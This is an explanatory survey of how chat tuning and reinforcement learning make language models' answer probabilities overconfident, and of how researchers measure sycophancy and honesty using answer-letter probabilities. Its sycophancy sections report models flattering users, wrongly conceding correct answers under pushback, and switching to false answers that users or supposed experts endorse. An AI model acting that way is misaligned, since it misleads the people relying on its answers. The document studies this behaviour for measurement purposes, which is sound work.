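In a quick additional experiment, the researchers tested versions of these models that Anthropic had trained with reinforcement learning to be helpful and harmless. The models' calibration looked very poor, but dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected it on three tests. With two options, a probability of 99% corresponds to log-odds of 4.60. Dividing by 2.5 gives 1.84, or a probability of 86%. Since the same temperature worked on all three tests, the reinforcement learning seems to have mainly scaled up the gaps between logits. Kadavath and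 colleagues warned that more intensive training might distort the probabilities in ways that adjusting the temperature could not correct.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the best-known example. It plots the probabilities of the letters A to D against accuracy on part of MMLU, a collection of exam questions. The pre-trained model was highly calibrated, but post-training, which includes chat tuning, significantly reduced its calibration. *DiCal* (2026) found the same pattern on MMLU with Llama 3.1 8B. The base version was well calibrated, while the post-trained versions were significantly overconfident.

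The same probability can correspond to very different accuracy in different models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on questions from the US medical licensing exam. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

### How a reward changes the odds

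Reinforcement learning has no built-in reason to stop at the right probability. Take the two-option questions on which a model's preferred letter is right 60% of the time, and suppose each correct answer earns a reward of 1. If the model gives that letter with probability q, its average reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

which is highest when q is 1. The model earns most by giving the likelier letter every time, whereas next-token training would have kept the probability at 60%.

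Developers often limit this effect by adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the idealised case, training maximises

average reward − β × KL(trained model, base model)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the base model, and β sets the price of moving. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, explains that a large β keeps the model close to where it started, while a β near zero concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring replies that the starting model could have produced. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the exact solution:

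π*(reply) = π0(reply) × exp(reward / β) / Z

Here π0 is the base model's probability, π* is the probability after training, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the formula is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or from a program that checks answers.

The probability of a letter is the sum over all the answer-first replies that begin with it, which gives

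π*(letter) ∝ π0(letter) × E[exp(reward / β)]

where E is the average over the explanations that the base model would write after that letter.

Suppose the base model gives A and B 50% each. If every defence of A earns the same reward as every defence of B, training scales both probabilities equally and they stay at 50%. So being able to defend either answer equally well does not in itself make a model overconfident. If replies defending A always earn 0.1 more and β is 0.02, the odds for A grow by a factor of exp(0.1 / 0.02) = e⁵, or about 148, and its probability rises to about 99.3%. If β were 0.1, the same gap would raise it only to 73%. The final probability does not show whether the gap exists because A is correct or because human raters prefer the tone of its defence.

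The two letters can end up with very different probabilities even if their average rewards are equal. Suppose every explanation for A earns 0.5, while half of those for B earn 0.4 and half earn 0.6. With β at 0.02, the better explanations for B get so much weight that B's probability ends up at about 98.7%. For this reason, *Q♯* (2025), which studies the token-by-token version of the problem, warns against reweighting a model by its plain expected reward under this kind of penalty.

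A reward for correct answers does depend on the evidence, but it still inflates the probabilities. Suppose a model cannot tell the questions of a certain kind apart, A is right with frequency p, and the base model is calibrated. Choosing A then earns 2p − 1 more on average than choosing B, so after training

log-odds of A = ln(p / (1 − p)) + (2p − 1) / β

With β at 0.1, a frequency of 55% becomes a probability of 77%, 60% becomes 92%, and 80% becomes 99.9%. In this idealised case, the probabilities are no longer calibrated because they are all too high, but they stay in the right order, so answers with higher probabilities are still more likely to be right.

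These results assume that training reaches the exact optimum, that the model can represent it, and that the penalty measures divergence from the base model. In practice, training uses a limited number of samples and stops early, and it usually starts from a model already tuned on example dialogues. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance. Some developers omit the penalty. The formula therefore cannot predict how confident a particular chat model will be, but it does show that a letter's probability can depend on the reward gap and β as well as on the evidence.

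The formula also applies only to the prompts used in training. A model could become overconfident on other questions if the effect spreads to them. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models become overconfident because preference collapse, a concentration of probability on preferred replies, generalises from preference training to answering questions.

### Sampling answers and comparing their meanings

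An open question such as "What is the capital of France?" has many correct replies, including "Paris" and "It's Paris". To measure a model's confidence on such questions, Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 replies to each, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as its confidence. If 35 of the 50 replies meant Paris, the confidence was 70%. For multiple-choice questions, this is equivalent to estimating how often the model would choose each letter.

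They ran more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were, and more accurate models were not better calibrated. But Kadavath and colleagues had found that the calibration of answer letters improved with model size.

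Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation depends on a model being able to predict its own likely answers before it starts writing, because to adjust the probability of eventually answering "Paris", it has to adjust the probabilities for its first token. It does not need to know which answer is correct. The researchers tested this by training a small add-on for Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from a school mathematics problem alone, which answers the model would give. Where the add-on could learn this more easily, the model was generally better calibrated. The researchers fully prove only part of the explanation and prove weaker versions of the other steps.

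The theory also assumes that the questions resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect models to do worse on TruthfulQA because its questions target misconceptions that people often repeat. Kadavath and colleagues' good result on the same questions does not necessarily contradict this, since their models could see the options before answering.

Many of the chat-tuned models were miscalibrated, and they were usually overconfident. Of three versions of Mistral 7B, the base version and one trained on example dialogues were better calibrated than the third, which had also gone through direct preference optimisation. This method trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. The result fits the theory, because training on dialogues still uses the next-token loss and preference optimisation does not.

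Written reasoning also disrupted calibration on mathematics, but in base models it made confidence too low. Suppose 30 of 50 attempts at a problem reach the right answer and the other 20 reach various wrong ones. The model's confidence in its most common answer is 60%, but if that answer is right on almost every such problem, the confidence should be close to 100%. The same base models were calibrated when they had to answer immediately, so mathematics itself was not the cause. With reasoning, they often could not predict their answer before working it out. Chat-tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on the school problems and overconfident on the harder, competition-style set.

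### Comparing chat models with their base versions

In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured confidence in chat-tuned models' answers in two ways, using either the chat model's own probabilities or those its base version assigned to the same text. In both cases they averaged the probabilities over all the tokens in the answer. The table gives the calibration error for MMLU and two sets of open questions.

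| Chat model | MMLU, chat | MMLU, base | TriviaQA, chat | TriviaQA, base | Natural Questions, chat | Natural Questions, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.107 | 0.038 | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.453 | 0.246 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.257 | 0.039 | 0.341 | 0.112 | 0.556 | 0.316 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.247 | 0.047 | 0.212 | 0.027 | 0.440 | 0.230 |

The base model's probabilities were better in every case, although on Natural Questions they were still far from calibrated.

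Averaging over tokens makes the results for open questions harder to interpret. If a model gives five predictable words 100% each and the final word, "Paris", 40%, the average is 90%, which hides the low probability of the word that answers the question. A base model may also give a chat model's answer lower probabilities because of its phrasing rather than its content. These problems are smaller on MMLU, where the model chooses from a list, and the difference there is still large.

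OLMo 2 has public versions from each stage of chat tuning. Its calibration error on TriviaQA rose from 0.027 in the base model to 0.163 after training on example dialogues, 0.196 after preference optimisation, and 0.212 after reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Nakkiran and colleagues found the same order for Mistral, but in OLMo 2 most of the increase came in the first stage. The two studies used different models and different measures of confidence, so it is unclear how much dialogue training alone harms calibration.

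### Letters that follow written reasoning

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, measured the probability that models assign to their final answer after written reasoning. They sampled 64 replies per question from three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using common-sense questions and prompts to be classified as safe or unsafe. In 94.6% to 99.9% of replies, depending on the model and task, the model assigned its final answer a probability above 0.99, whether or not it was right.

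Yaldiz and colleagues use "base" to mean Qwen3 before their own fine-tuning, so the result does not contradict the evidence that models trained only on next-token prediction are well calibrated.

To find out what the final probability depended on, the researchers replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning it had written for another question, which supported a different answer. The model switched to that answer in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability extremely close to 1. The final token repeated the conclusion of the text, even when the text was about something else. The model may still have represented some uncertainty in its activations, which this test did not examine.

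Sampling many pieces of reasoning gives a more informative figure, which measures how consistently the model's reasoning arrives at an answer. The overall probability of A is again a weighted average, this time over pieces of reasoning instead of opening words. Because the probability of A after any one piece is nearly always close to 0 or 1, the average is roughly the share of reasoning that ends in A. Suppose 60 out of 100 samples end in A and 40 in B. An evaluator who reads only one reply will see about 99% for A or about 99% for B, depending on which reply the software sampled. The 60% is not necessarily the probability that A is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues found that such a share can be too low on school mathematics. It would be too high for a model that makes the same mistake every time.

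### Restoring calibration

Yaldiz and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen3 models on 500 questions for each task, either by supervised training on the correct answers or by reinforcement learning that rewarded them. For the smallest model, the results on common-sense questions were:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 67.5% | 29.9 |
| Supervised training on answers | 68.6% | 7.4 |
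| Reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 24.4 |
| Reinforcement learning with a calibration term | 73.7% | 16.0 |

Supervised training greatly improved calibration, including on science questions not used in training, where the calibration error fell from 19.0 to 4.6. The theory predicts this improvement because the training applied the next-token loss directly to the answer. However, the supervised models learned to answer without reasoning, while the reinforcement-learning models reasoned first. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from removing the reasoning that would have determined the answer.

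Ordinary reinforcement learning barely changed the model's confidence. A model that gives every answer a probability of 98% has a calibration error of 98 minus its accuracy, which would be 30.5 before this training and 24.3 after it. The measured errors are very close to these, so nearly all of the apparent improvement in calibration came from higher accuracy.

Yaldiz and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning failed here because the models produced almost no moderately confident replies to reinforce. The reward would not have favoured such replies anyway, because it depended only on whether the final answer was right. The calibration term addressed this by pushing the options' probabilities towards equality after a wrong answer and the chosen option's probability towards 100% after a right one. It did not fully calibrate the smallest model, but it shows that developers can train a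 model so that the probability of its answer letter carries some information about confidence, even when the letter follows reasoning.

Rescaling requires less work than retraining, but a temperature that suits one set of questions may not suit another. Tan and colleagues fitted a temperature to Llama 3.1 8B using labelled answers from TriviaQA, which reduced the model's error on that set from 0.173 to 0.023. When they applied temperatures fitted on one set of open questions to another, the error was on average 0.089 higher than when they fitted and tested on the same set. They attribute this to differences in accuracy between the sets, because the best temperature depends on how often the model is right.

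Tan and colleagues also found a way to recover the base model's confidence without labelled answers. They trained a linear map from the chat model's final activations to those of the base model, then used the base model's output layer to calculate probabilities. On MMLU, this gave errors of 0.034 for Llama, 0.089 for Qwen and 0.053 for OLMo, all much lower than the errors from the chat models' own probabilities. Chat tuning had evidently not erased the information needed to estimate a better-calibrated probability.

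### Ranking answers without calibration

An inflated probability can still help identify which answers are likely to be right. Suppose a model gives every correct answer 99.9% and every wrong answer 99%. If half of its answers are wrong, it is badly calibrated, but a threshold of 99.5% separates the two groups perfectly. The AUC, which depends only on how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, is 1 here. A model that gives every answer 72% has an AUC of 0.5, even if exactly 72% of its answers are right and it is therefore perfectly calibrated.

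Rescaling with a single temperature cannot improve the ranking on two-option questions, because it changes the probabilities but keeps them in the same order. With more options it may reorder some answers, because an answer's rescaled probability also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the other options.

*Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024) reports both findings for multiple-choice questions. More recent evidence comes from Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, who tested three chat-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on open factual questions with short answers. They looked at the first token of the answer itself, skipping any introduction such as "Answer:", and calculated

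first-token confidence = 1 − H / ln 100

where H is the entropy of the 100 most probable tokens after renormalising. The score is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely.

First-token confidence had an average AUC of 0.820 across the three models and two sets of questions. Sampling ten more answers and measuring how many agreed in meaning with the original gave 0.793, and asking the model to state its confidence as a number gave 0.700. The advantage over sampling was statistically significant in only three of the six comparisons, so Gabriel and Wang claim that the two methods perform about equally well and that first-token confidence needs far less computation. Its lowest AUC was 0.727, for Mistral 7B on TriviaQA. It cannot reliably catch false answers that a model gives with high confidence, and using it to decide when to trust a model requires first setting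 a threshold on questions from the same field.

Each first token in this test began an answer. When a reply opens with reasoning instead, the first token's probability is a poor guide to whether the answer is correct, as *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* showed using forced openings.

In open answers, a model can also divide its probability among several wordings of the same answer. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* examined wrong answers from chat-tuned Qwen and Llama models and found that in 16% to 47% of them, depending on the model, the correct answer had substantial probability when the probabilities of its different wordings were added together. This share increased with model size. With lettered options, the probability need not be divided this way, because each option has only one label.

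## Measuring sycophancy from answer letters

A chat model's probabilities may be too high and still change in an informative way when the prompt changes. If a user mentions an opinion, for example, the probability of the answer that matches it might rise from 60% to 90%. That increase could be interpreted as sycophancy. One of the first large tests of sycophancy relied on the probabilities of answer letters, and researchers still disagree about what it measured.

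### The test by Perez and colleagues

In 2022 Perez and colleagues at Anthropic wrote prompts in which a user gives a short biography that reveals an opinion, then asks a question with two lettered answers. For example, a user might mention a career in philosophy and a belief in free will, then ask whether free will exists. The prompt starts the assistant's reply with "I believe the best answer is", and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the two letters. If the users hold each view equally often, a model that ignores the biographies should favour the user's answer about half the time.

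The questions came from a survey of researchers who study language processing, a survey of philosophers, and a political quiz. Agreement with the user increased with model size. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, favoured the user's answer on more than 90% of the research and philosophy questions. A thousand steps of reinforcement learning from human preferences changed the agreement score by less than five percentage points, although the preference model that supplied the reward favoured agreement. Perez and colleagues suggested that the model with no reinforcement learning had learned to agree from the many internet conversations between people who share views.

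### The same test on OpenAI's models

Soon afterwards, an outside researcher ran the research questions on OpenAI's models and got a very different result:

| Model | Training | Average probability of the user's answer |
|---|---|---|
| curie | Base | 48% |
| davinci | Base | 49% |
| code-davinci-002 | Base | 57% |
| davinci-instruct-beta | Example replies | 53% |
| text-davinci-001 | Example replies and highly rated model replies | 60% |
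| text-davinci-002 | Example replies and highly rated model replies | 95% |
| text-davinci-003 | Reinforcement learning | 93% |

The researcher repeated the analysis more carefully in 2023 and again found that the base models scored close to 50%. Reinforcement learning can't fully explain the high scores, because OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 without it.

The replication's disagreement with Anthropic is far too large to be explained by how its prompt ended. The replication had left out "I believe the best answer is" and ended the prompt with just an opening bracket. Adding the phrase moved davinci from 53.7% to 56.7% and davinci-002, a newer base model, from 53.5% to 52.6%.

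The two analyses also used different statistics. Perez and colleagues measured the share of questions on which the agreeing letter was more probable, while the replication averaged that letter's probability. If a model gives the agreeing letter 55% on every question, the average is 55% but the share is 100%. The two statistics can also fall on opposite sides of 50%. If the agreeing letter gets 51% on six questions out of ten and 10% on the other four, the share is 60% and the average is 34.6%.

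The average predicts how often users would see agreement if the software sampled a letter according to the model's probabilities, and the share predicts how often they would see it if the software always took the more probable letter. The average also depends on overconfidence. If chat tuning multiplied all the log-odds by ten, a probability of 55% would become 88%, though the model would still favour the same answer to every question. The choice of statistic could therefore have explained the disagreement, but the results were very similar when the researcher recalculated them with the statistic from the original paper.

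Others wondered whether Anthropic's model with no reinforcement learning was really a base model. In earlier work, Anthropic had started reinforcement learning from a model already trained to behave as if it had just read fourteen polite, helpful conversations, which might well have made it agreeable. Perez replied that the models in the paper had not been trained this way.

Some probabilities were also missing, because OpenAI disclosed only the five most probable tokens. For text-davinci-003, these often did not include the disagreeing letter. When a letter was missing, the researcher scored the question as complete agreement or complete disagreement. This matters little when the agreeing letter has most of the probability. If it has 90%, the missing letter ranks below four other tokens that share the remaining 10% with it, so it can have at most 2%. The renormalised probability of agreement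 is then at least 97.8%, and scoring it as 100% adds at most 2.2 percentage points. No other model had missing letters, so they cannot explain the low scores of the base models.

The difference between the two companies' base models remains unexplained. It may come from their training text, since people agree with each other more on some websites than on others. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) found a result similar to Anthropic's in Google's PaLM models, where agreement on questions without correct answers increased with size and with instruction tuning.

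A score near 50% is also ambiguous. A model that always answers "A" will score exactly 50% if "A" is the agreeing answer half the time, and so will a model that has not learned to use lettered options, as seems to have been true of GPT-NeoX-20B on science questions. This might explain the scores of OpenAI's older base models, though it is less plausible for the much more capable code-davinci-002. It would not explain why text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 scored 60% and 95% after the same kind of training. The researcher guessed that OpenAI had used different human feedback for them.

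### Tests based on written replies

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for sycophancy mainly in free text from five assistants, including Claude 2 and GPT-4. The assistants gave more positive feedback on a poem, argument or mathematical solution when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2. The assistants also often repeated a user's mistake about who had written a famous poem, even though they could name the right poet when asked.

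To test whether human preferences encourage sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of replies for 23 features, then used the features to predict which reply people had preferred. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors, but no feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about 6%, and people also favoured truthful replies. Optimising replies against a preference model increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) notes that the forms that increased during reinforcement learning were biased feedback and repeating users' mistakes. The small effect on answer letters found by Perez and colleagues therefore does not show that preference training has little effect on sycophancy in general.

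*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg et al., 2025) challenged three chat models' answers to mathematical and medical questions. Each challenge supported a wrong answer if the model had been right, and the right answer if it had been wrong. The models changed between right and wrong in 58.19% of cases, and the paper counted all of these changes as sycophancy. But in 43.52% of cases the model moved from a wrong answer to the right one, and in only 14.66% did it move the other way. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest overall rate, at 62.47%, but the lowest rate of changing to a wrong answer, at 9.25%. The overall rate can therefore make a model look more sycophantic because it accepts good corrections.

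*ELEPHANT*, by Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), covers emotional and moral support as well as factual agreement. Eleven models answered requests for advice, and GPT-4o classified their replies. The models validated the user's feelings or perspective in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for people answering the same requests. This may partly reflect different manners or moral norms. To control for norms, Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 descriptions of conflicts from an online forum whose readers had sided with the writer, and had GPT-4o retell each from the other person's side. On average, the models told both people that they were not in the wrong in 48% of conflicts. A model that judged the conflict consistently should not do this, although a retelling can also change which facts seem important. The models had to choose between two fixed verdicts in this part of the test, so it resembles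 a lettered question more than free conversation.

A recent measure tracks smaller changes in what a reply expresses. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, had language models write prompts about 349 claims, with users who ranged from sceptical to convinced. Other models judged how probable each prompt and each reply made the claim sound. For each claim, the researchers then fitted

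log-odds expressed in the reply = α + β × log-odds expressed by the user

and averaged β over the claims. The score is 100 times this average. At a score of 20, a user who moves from 50% to 90% would move the reply from 50% to about 61%.

Among current flagship models, scores in ordinary conversation ranged from about zero for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2. When users gave the model a task that took the claim for granted, Claude Fable 5's score rose to 19, and the highest score was 70. Botas and colleagues screened out prompts that contained new evidence, but the scores still depend on which model wrote the prompts. In conversation, every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on prompts by GPT-5.4-mini than on those by Gemini 3 Flash, though the models' ranking stayed much the same.

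### Four explanations for the same shift

A shift towards the user's answer can have at least four causes. One is that the model is predicting what an agreeable character would write. If people in similar texts usually agree with each other, a well-calibrated base model should give the agreeing letter a high probability, even if it has no tendency to please anyone. Chat-tuned models may still do this to some extent.

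Another is deference, in which the model gives the user's opinion more weight than it deserves as evidence. This is what sycophancy scores are supposed to measure.

The shift can also be a rational response to evidence. Suppose a user picks the right one of two answers 80% of the time. A model that starts at 50% should move to 80% for the user's answer. If it starts with 95% on A and the user favours B, the odds for A should fall from 19 to 19/4, or 4.75, which lowers the probability of A by about twelve percentage points, to 83%.

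Finally, the prompt may only break a tie. If a model gives two answers to a philosophical question almost equal probability, any small influence can decide which letter is more probable, even a passing mention of a letter, like those Yao and colleagues tested.

Readers cannot tell which of these causes was at work from a fluent defence of the user's answer, because each can put the same letter at the start of the reply. A model that was predicting an agreeable character and a model that had sensibly trusted an expert could both give good philosophical arguments for B. The same problem arises when a model changes its answer under pressure, as most of Wu's models did when the user called the other response better. Even if the explanation mentions the user's opinion, readers cannot tell from it whether the model gave that opinion too much weight.

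### Comparing the user with someone else

If a model responds to an opinion as evidence, it should also respond when someone other than the user holds it. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, asked models how probable an outcome was, such as a particular ending to a negotiation. They gave no opinion in one version of the prompt, attributed an opinion to a named third person in another, and had the user express it in the last. They then calculated

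effect of the user = log-odds with the user's opinion − log-odds with the third person's opinion

For GPT-4o-mini, the user's opinion raised the log-odds by 0.398 compared with no opinion, but the third person's opinion raised them by 0.323. Only the remaining 0.075 was specific to the user, an increase of about 8% in the odds. Phi-4 had a smaller total shift, 0.294, but a larger user-specific one, 0.201. Comparing only the answers with and without the user's opinion would have wrongly ranked GPT-4o-mini as the more sycophantic model.

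Atwell and colleagues also checked whether the models' probabilities were consistent with each other. They asked each model how probable an outcome X was before and after some evidence E, and how probable E would be if X were true or false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the model should have reached:

P*(X | E) = P(E | X) P(X) / [P(E | X) P(X) + P(E | not X) P(not X)]

Suppose a model gives claim X a prior probability of 40%, and gives evidence E a probability of 60% if X is true and 20% if X is false. After seeing E, it should give X a probability of about 67%. If it states 60% on its own but 70% when the user supports X, the user's opinion has moved it closer to the Bayesian answer. Atwell and colleagues found this pattern in models that had reacted too weakly to the evidence. When a model had already overreacted, the user's opinion increased its error.

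The benchmark P* accounts for E but not for the user's opinion, which amounts to assuming that the opinion has no value as evidence. The comparison with a third person avoids this assumption but requires the user and the third person to be equally well informed. *BASIL* also used probabilities that the models wrote out as percentages, so the published results may not carry over to letter probabilities, although the same subtraction works for them.

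Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, varied the source of the suggested answer more widely, using four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They took exam questions that a model had answered correctly and added a claim that a particular wrong option was right. The models followed the claim somewhat more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, but much more often when it came from an apparently credible source such as an expert or reference work. When a user and a more trustworthy source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly switched to the source's.

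Shapira and colleagues also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's claim had about the same effect in both cases, which is evidence against the models seeking approval. However, the researchers told the models in both cases that only factual correctness would count, which may have reduced any tendency to please the user.

In a further comparison, the model had initially been wrong and half of the suggestions were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. Part of Opus's low rate reflects a general reluctance to change its answer rather than less sycophancy, because it adopted suggestions from a credible source only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) proposes tests that would detect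 this by challenging the model without evidence, giving it a useful reference note, and presenting the same note as the user's own claim. A model that resists the challenge but also ignores the note has not learned to weigh evidence.

Giving in to users and accepting corrections from reliable sources seem to depend partly on the same weights. In two small open models, Shapira and colleagues zeroed the 1,000 weights that contributed most to sycophantic answers but little to ordinary ones. The models then gave in to users less often, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. General performance hardly changed.

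Ben Natan and Tsur (2026), in *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, asked models who had won a bet about a fact between the user and a friend. The user was right in half the prompts, so an unbiased model should have chosen the user 50% of the time. From the published percentages, GPT-4o chose the user in 53.0% of cases and a Gemini 2.5 model in 56.1%, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the user in 43.1% and Mistral Large in 45.3%. The order of the claims also affected the result. When the user was wrong, Gemini chose the user 12.5% of the time if the user's claim came first and 23.9% if it came last. A test that always put the user's claim last would have counted part of this order effect as sycophancy.

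### Following the probabilities under pressure

*PARROT* (Çelebi, El Hussieni and Ezerceli, 2025) tested 22 models on 1,302 exam questions, each in a neutral version and a version that ended with a false claim from a supposed expert, such as a physician confident that option B is correct. It recorded the models' answers and, where possible, the probabilities of the answer letters.

GPT-4 gave the expert's wrong answer 80% of the time. Its average probability for the correct letter fell by 0.51, and its average probability for the expert's letter rose by 0.69. GPT-4.1 followed the expert 10% of the time, and the same two probabilities changed by only 0.01 and 0.02 on average. GPT-5 followed the expert about 4% of the time, but the paper has no usable data on confidence for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several other models.

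The neutral version shows how many of these answers the expert changed. GPT-5 gave the expert's answer on 47 questions, but it had already chosen that answer on 35 of them in the neutral version. Only 12 of its 1,302 answers changed to match the expert's, compared with 920 for GPT-4.

The changes in probability are harder to compare between models, because Çelebi and colleagues divided each model's log-probabilities by its own temperature, from 1 to 5, to reduce overconfidence. Suppose that pressure changes the log-odds of the correct answer over one alternative from 4 to −1. At a temperature of 1, the correct answer's probability falls from 98% to 27%, a drop of 71 percentage points. At a temperature of 5, it falls from 69% to 45%, a drop of 24 points. The paper also lists the answer and the explanation in both orders when it describes the required reply. If the explanation came first, the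 letter probability would mostly have reflected a conclusion the model had already written.

*Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) defines sycophancy as a shift of probability towards the label that a user wrongly supports. It measures this shift in 19 models with four amounts of evidence and four user settings, which makes it possible to see whether evidence in the prompt protects a model against user pressure.

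### Separating the margin from the push

A model may keep its answer because pressure hardly affects it, or because it preferred that answer so strongly that a large shift was not enough to change it. In June 2026, De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, separated these two possibilities. They tested 56 versions of open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters on factual questions with one correct answer and one plausible wrong one, called the bait. They measured the margin

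S = log P(truth) − log P(bait)

and averaged it over both positions of the correct answer. Let S₀ be the margin for a neutral prompt and S_t the margin when the prompt supports the bait. The push is then

ΔS = S_t − S₀

The researchers kept only questions where S₀ was positive and the model had given the correct answer in at least one of 20 free replies. An answer flips when S_t is negative, which happens when −ΔS is greater than S₀.

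Suppose one model has a log-odds margin of 3 in favour of the true answer, which is a 95% preference, and another has a margin of 1, which is 73%. If pressure lowers both margins by 2, the first model's preference falls to 73% and its answer stays the same, while the second's falls to 27% and its answer flips. A flip rate would make the first model look resistant, even though pressure moved both margins equally.

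A supposed expert's endorsement of the bait flipped the most answers, at 55%. A user who was very sure of the bait flipped 47%, almost the same as a random person's testimonial at 46%, and a user who was very unsure flipped 17%. Prompts that only described the user as a child or a professor flipped less than 1%, so a biography alone had little effect on these factual questions. These control prompts did not endorse any answer, so they do not rule out that mentioning the bait contributed to the flips. Mentioning it cannot be the whole cause, because the flip rate also depended heavily on who endorsed the bait and how confidently.

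### Base and chat-tuned models under pressure

De Marez and colleagues compared 23 chat-tuned models with their base versions. On questions where both versions initially favoured the truth, pressure flipped 23.3% of the base models' answers and 16.3% of the chat-tuned models'. The chat-tuned models' margins were larger by a median of 10.75 logits, but pressure moved these models further towards the bait than it moved the base models, by a median of 2.67 logits.

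These raw figures partly reflect overconfidence. If chat tuning only multiplied every logit by k, the margin under pressure would change from S₀ + ΔS to k(S₀ + ΔS). Both the margin and the push would grow, but the sign would stay the same, so the same answers would flip. The chat-tuned models' margins were spread 3.9 times as widely as the base models'. After dividing by each model's own spread, the researchers still found clearly larger margins in the chat-tuned models, by 1.10 standard deviations, but no detectable difference in how far pressure moved the margins. Chat tuning seems to have protected answers mainly by strengthening the initial preference for the truth.

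The benefit of chat tuning depended on model size. The chat-tuned version was more resistant to its most damaging form of pressure in 17 of the 23 pairs. Five of the six exceptions had at most 4 billion parameters, and the other was Qwen3-14B. Larger chat-tuned models flipped less often than smaller ones. Flip rates among base models showed no clear trend with size, although the larger models usually had larger margins under pressure.

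These results suggest why opinion questions could produce such high scores. If a model initially gives two philosophical positions nearly equal probability, even a weak push will change which letter is more probable. The results do not settle the disagreement between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, because opinion questions have no agreed correct answer. But they show that two companies can correctly reach opposite conclusions about whether chat tuning reduces or increases sycophancy if they test models of different sizes.

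De Marez and colleagues suggest that training a model to be less overconfident might shrink its margins and make it easier to sway. Dividing all the logits by one temperature could not make it easier to sway, because this scales the margins and the effect of pressure by the same factor and so changes no answers. Retraining could, if it reduced the margins more than the effect of pressure. The evidence so far comes from two-option questions with a fixed "Answer:" ending, and the comparison of base and chat-tuned models used only 87 distinct questions.

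### What comparing two letter probabilities removes

Letter probabilities have an important advantage in such paired tests. Suppose a model's log-odds for A over B are b + c, where b is its preference for the label A and c is its preference for what option A says. If a user's support for A adds s, then

change in log-odds = (b + c + s) − (b + c) = s

The label preference cancels out, even if it is large and the evaluator doesn't know its size. If a model gives A 93% before the user speaks and 97% afterwards, the odds of A have grown by a factor of about 2.4. The same factor would raise an option that started at 7% to about 15%, so the same change in log-odds can be a change of four or eight percentage points in probability.

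The cancellation works only if adding the user's opinion to the prompt doesn't change the label preference. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) adds a safeguard by showing each of 300 philosophy questions in both answer orders, because Gemma 2 27B had a 93% bias towards option A. It then measures how much an intervention changes the log-odds of the answer that matches the user's opinion. If the user's message names a letter, the evaluator also needs a control prompt that mentions the same letter without endorsing it. Subtracting the control result removes the effect of mentioning the letter.

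Paired letter probabilities can also reveal pressure that has not yet changed an answer and that a written reply might not express.

However, subtraction does not correct for a change in response style. Suppose a model puts 98% of its probability on the option letters when the prompt is neutral, but only 5% when the user gives an opinion, because it then tends to begin its reply with "I understand" or "That's". The renormalised probability of the user's answer may rise sharply even if the model disagrees with the user in most of its full replies. An evaluator would have to compare the total probability on the letters under the two prompts to notice the change.

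## Testing honesty without a reliable measure of belief

A model that answers "true" on its own and "false" after a user objects may be giving in, responding to evidence or lying. To call the second answer a lie, an evaluator has to know what the model believed when it gave it. *The MASK Benchmark* adapts a standard philosophical definition, on which a speaker lies by

making a statement S when S ≠ B, with the intent that the receiver believe S

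where B is what the speaker believes. The transcript contains S, but the evaluator has to establish B and the intent in some other way.

### Lies, errors and confabulations

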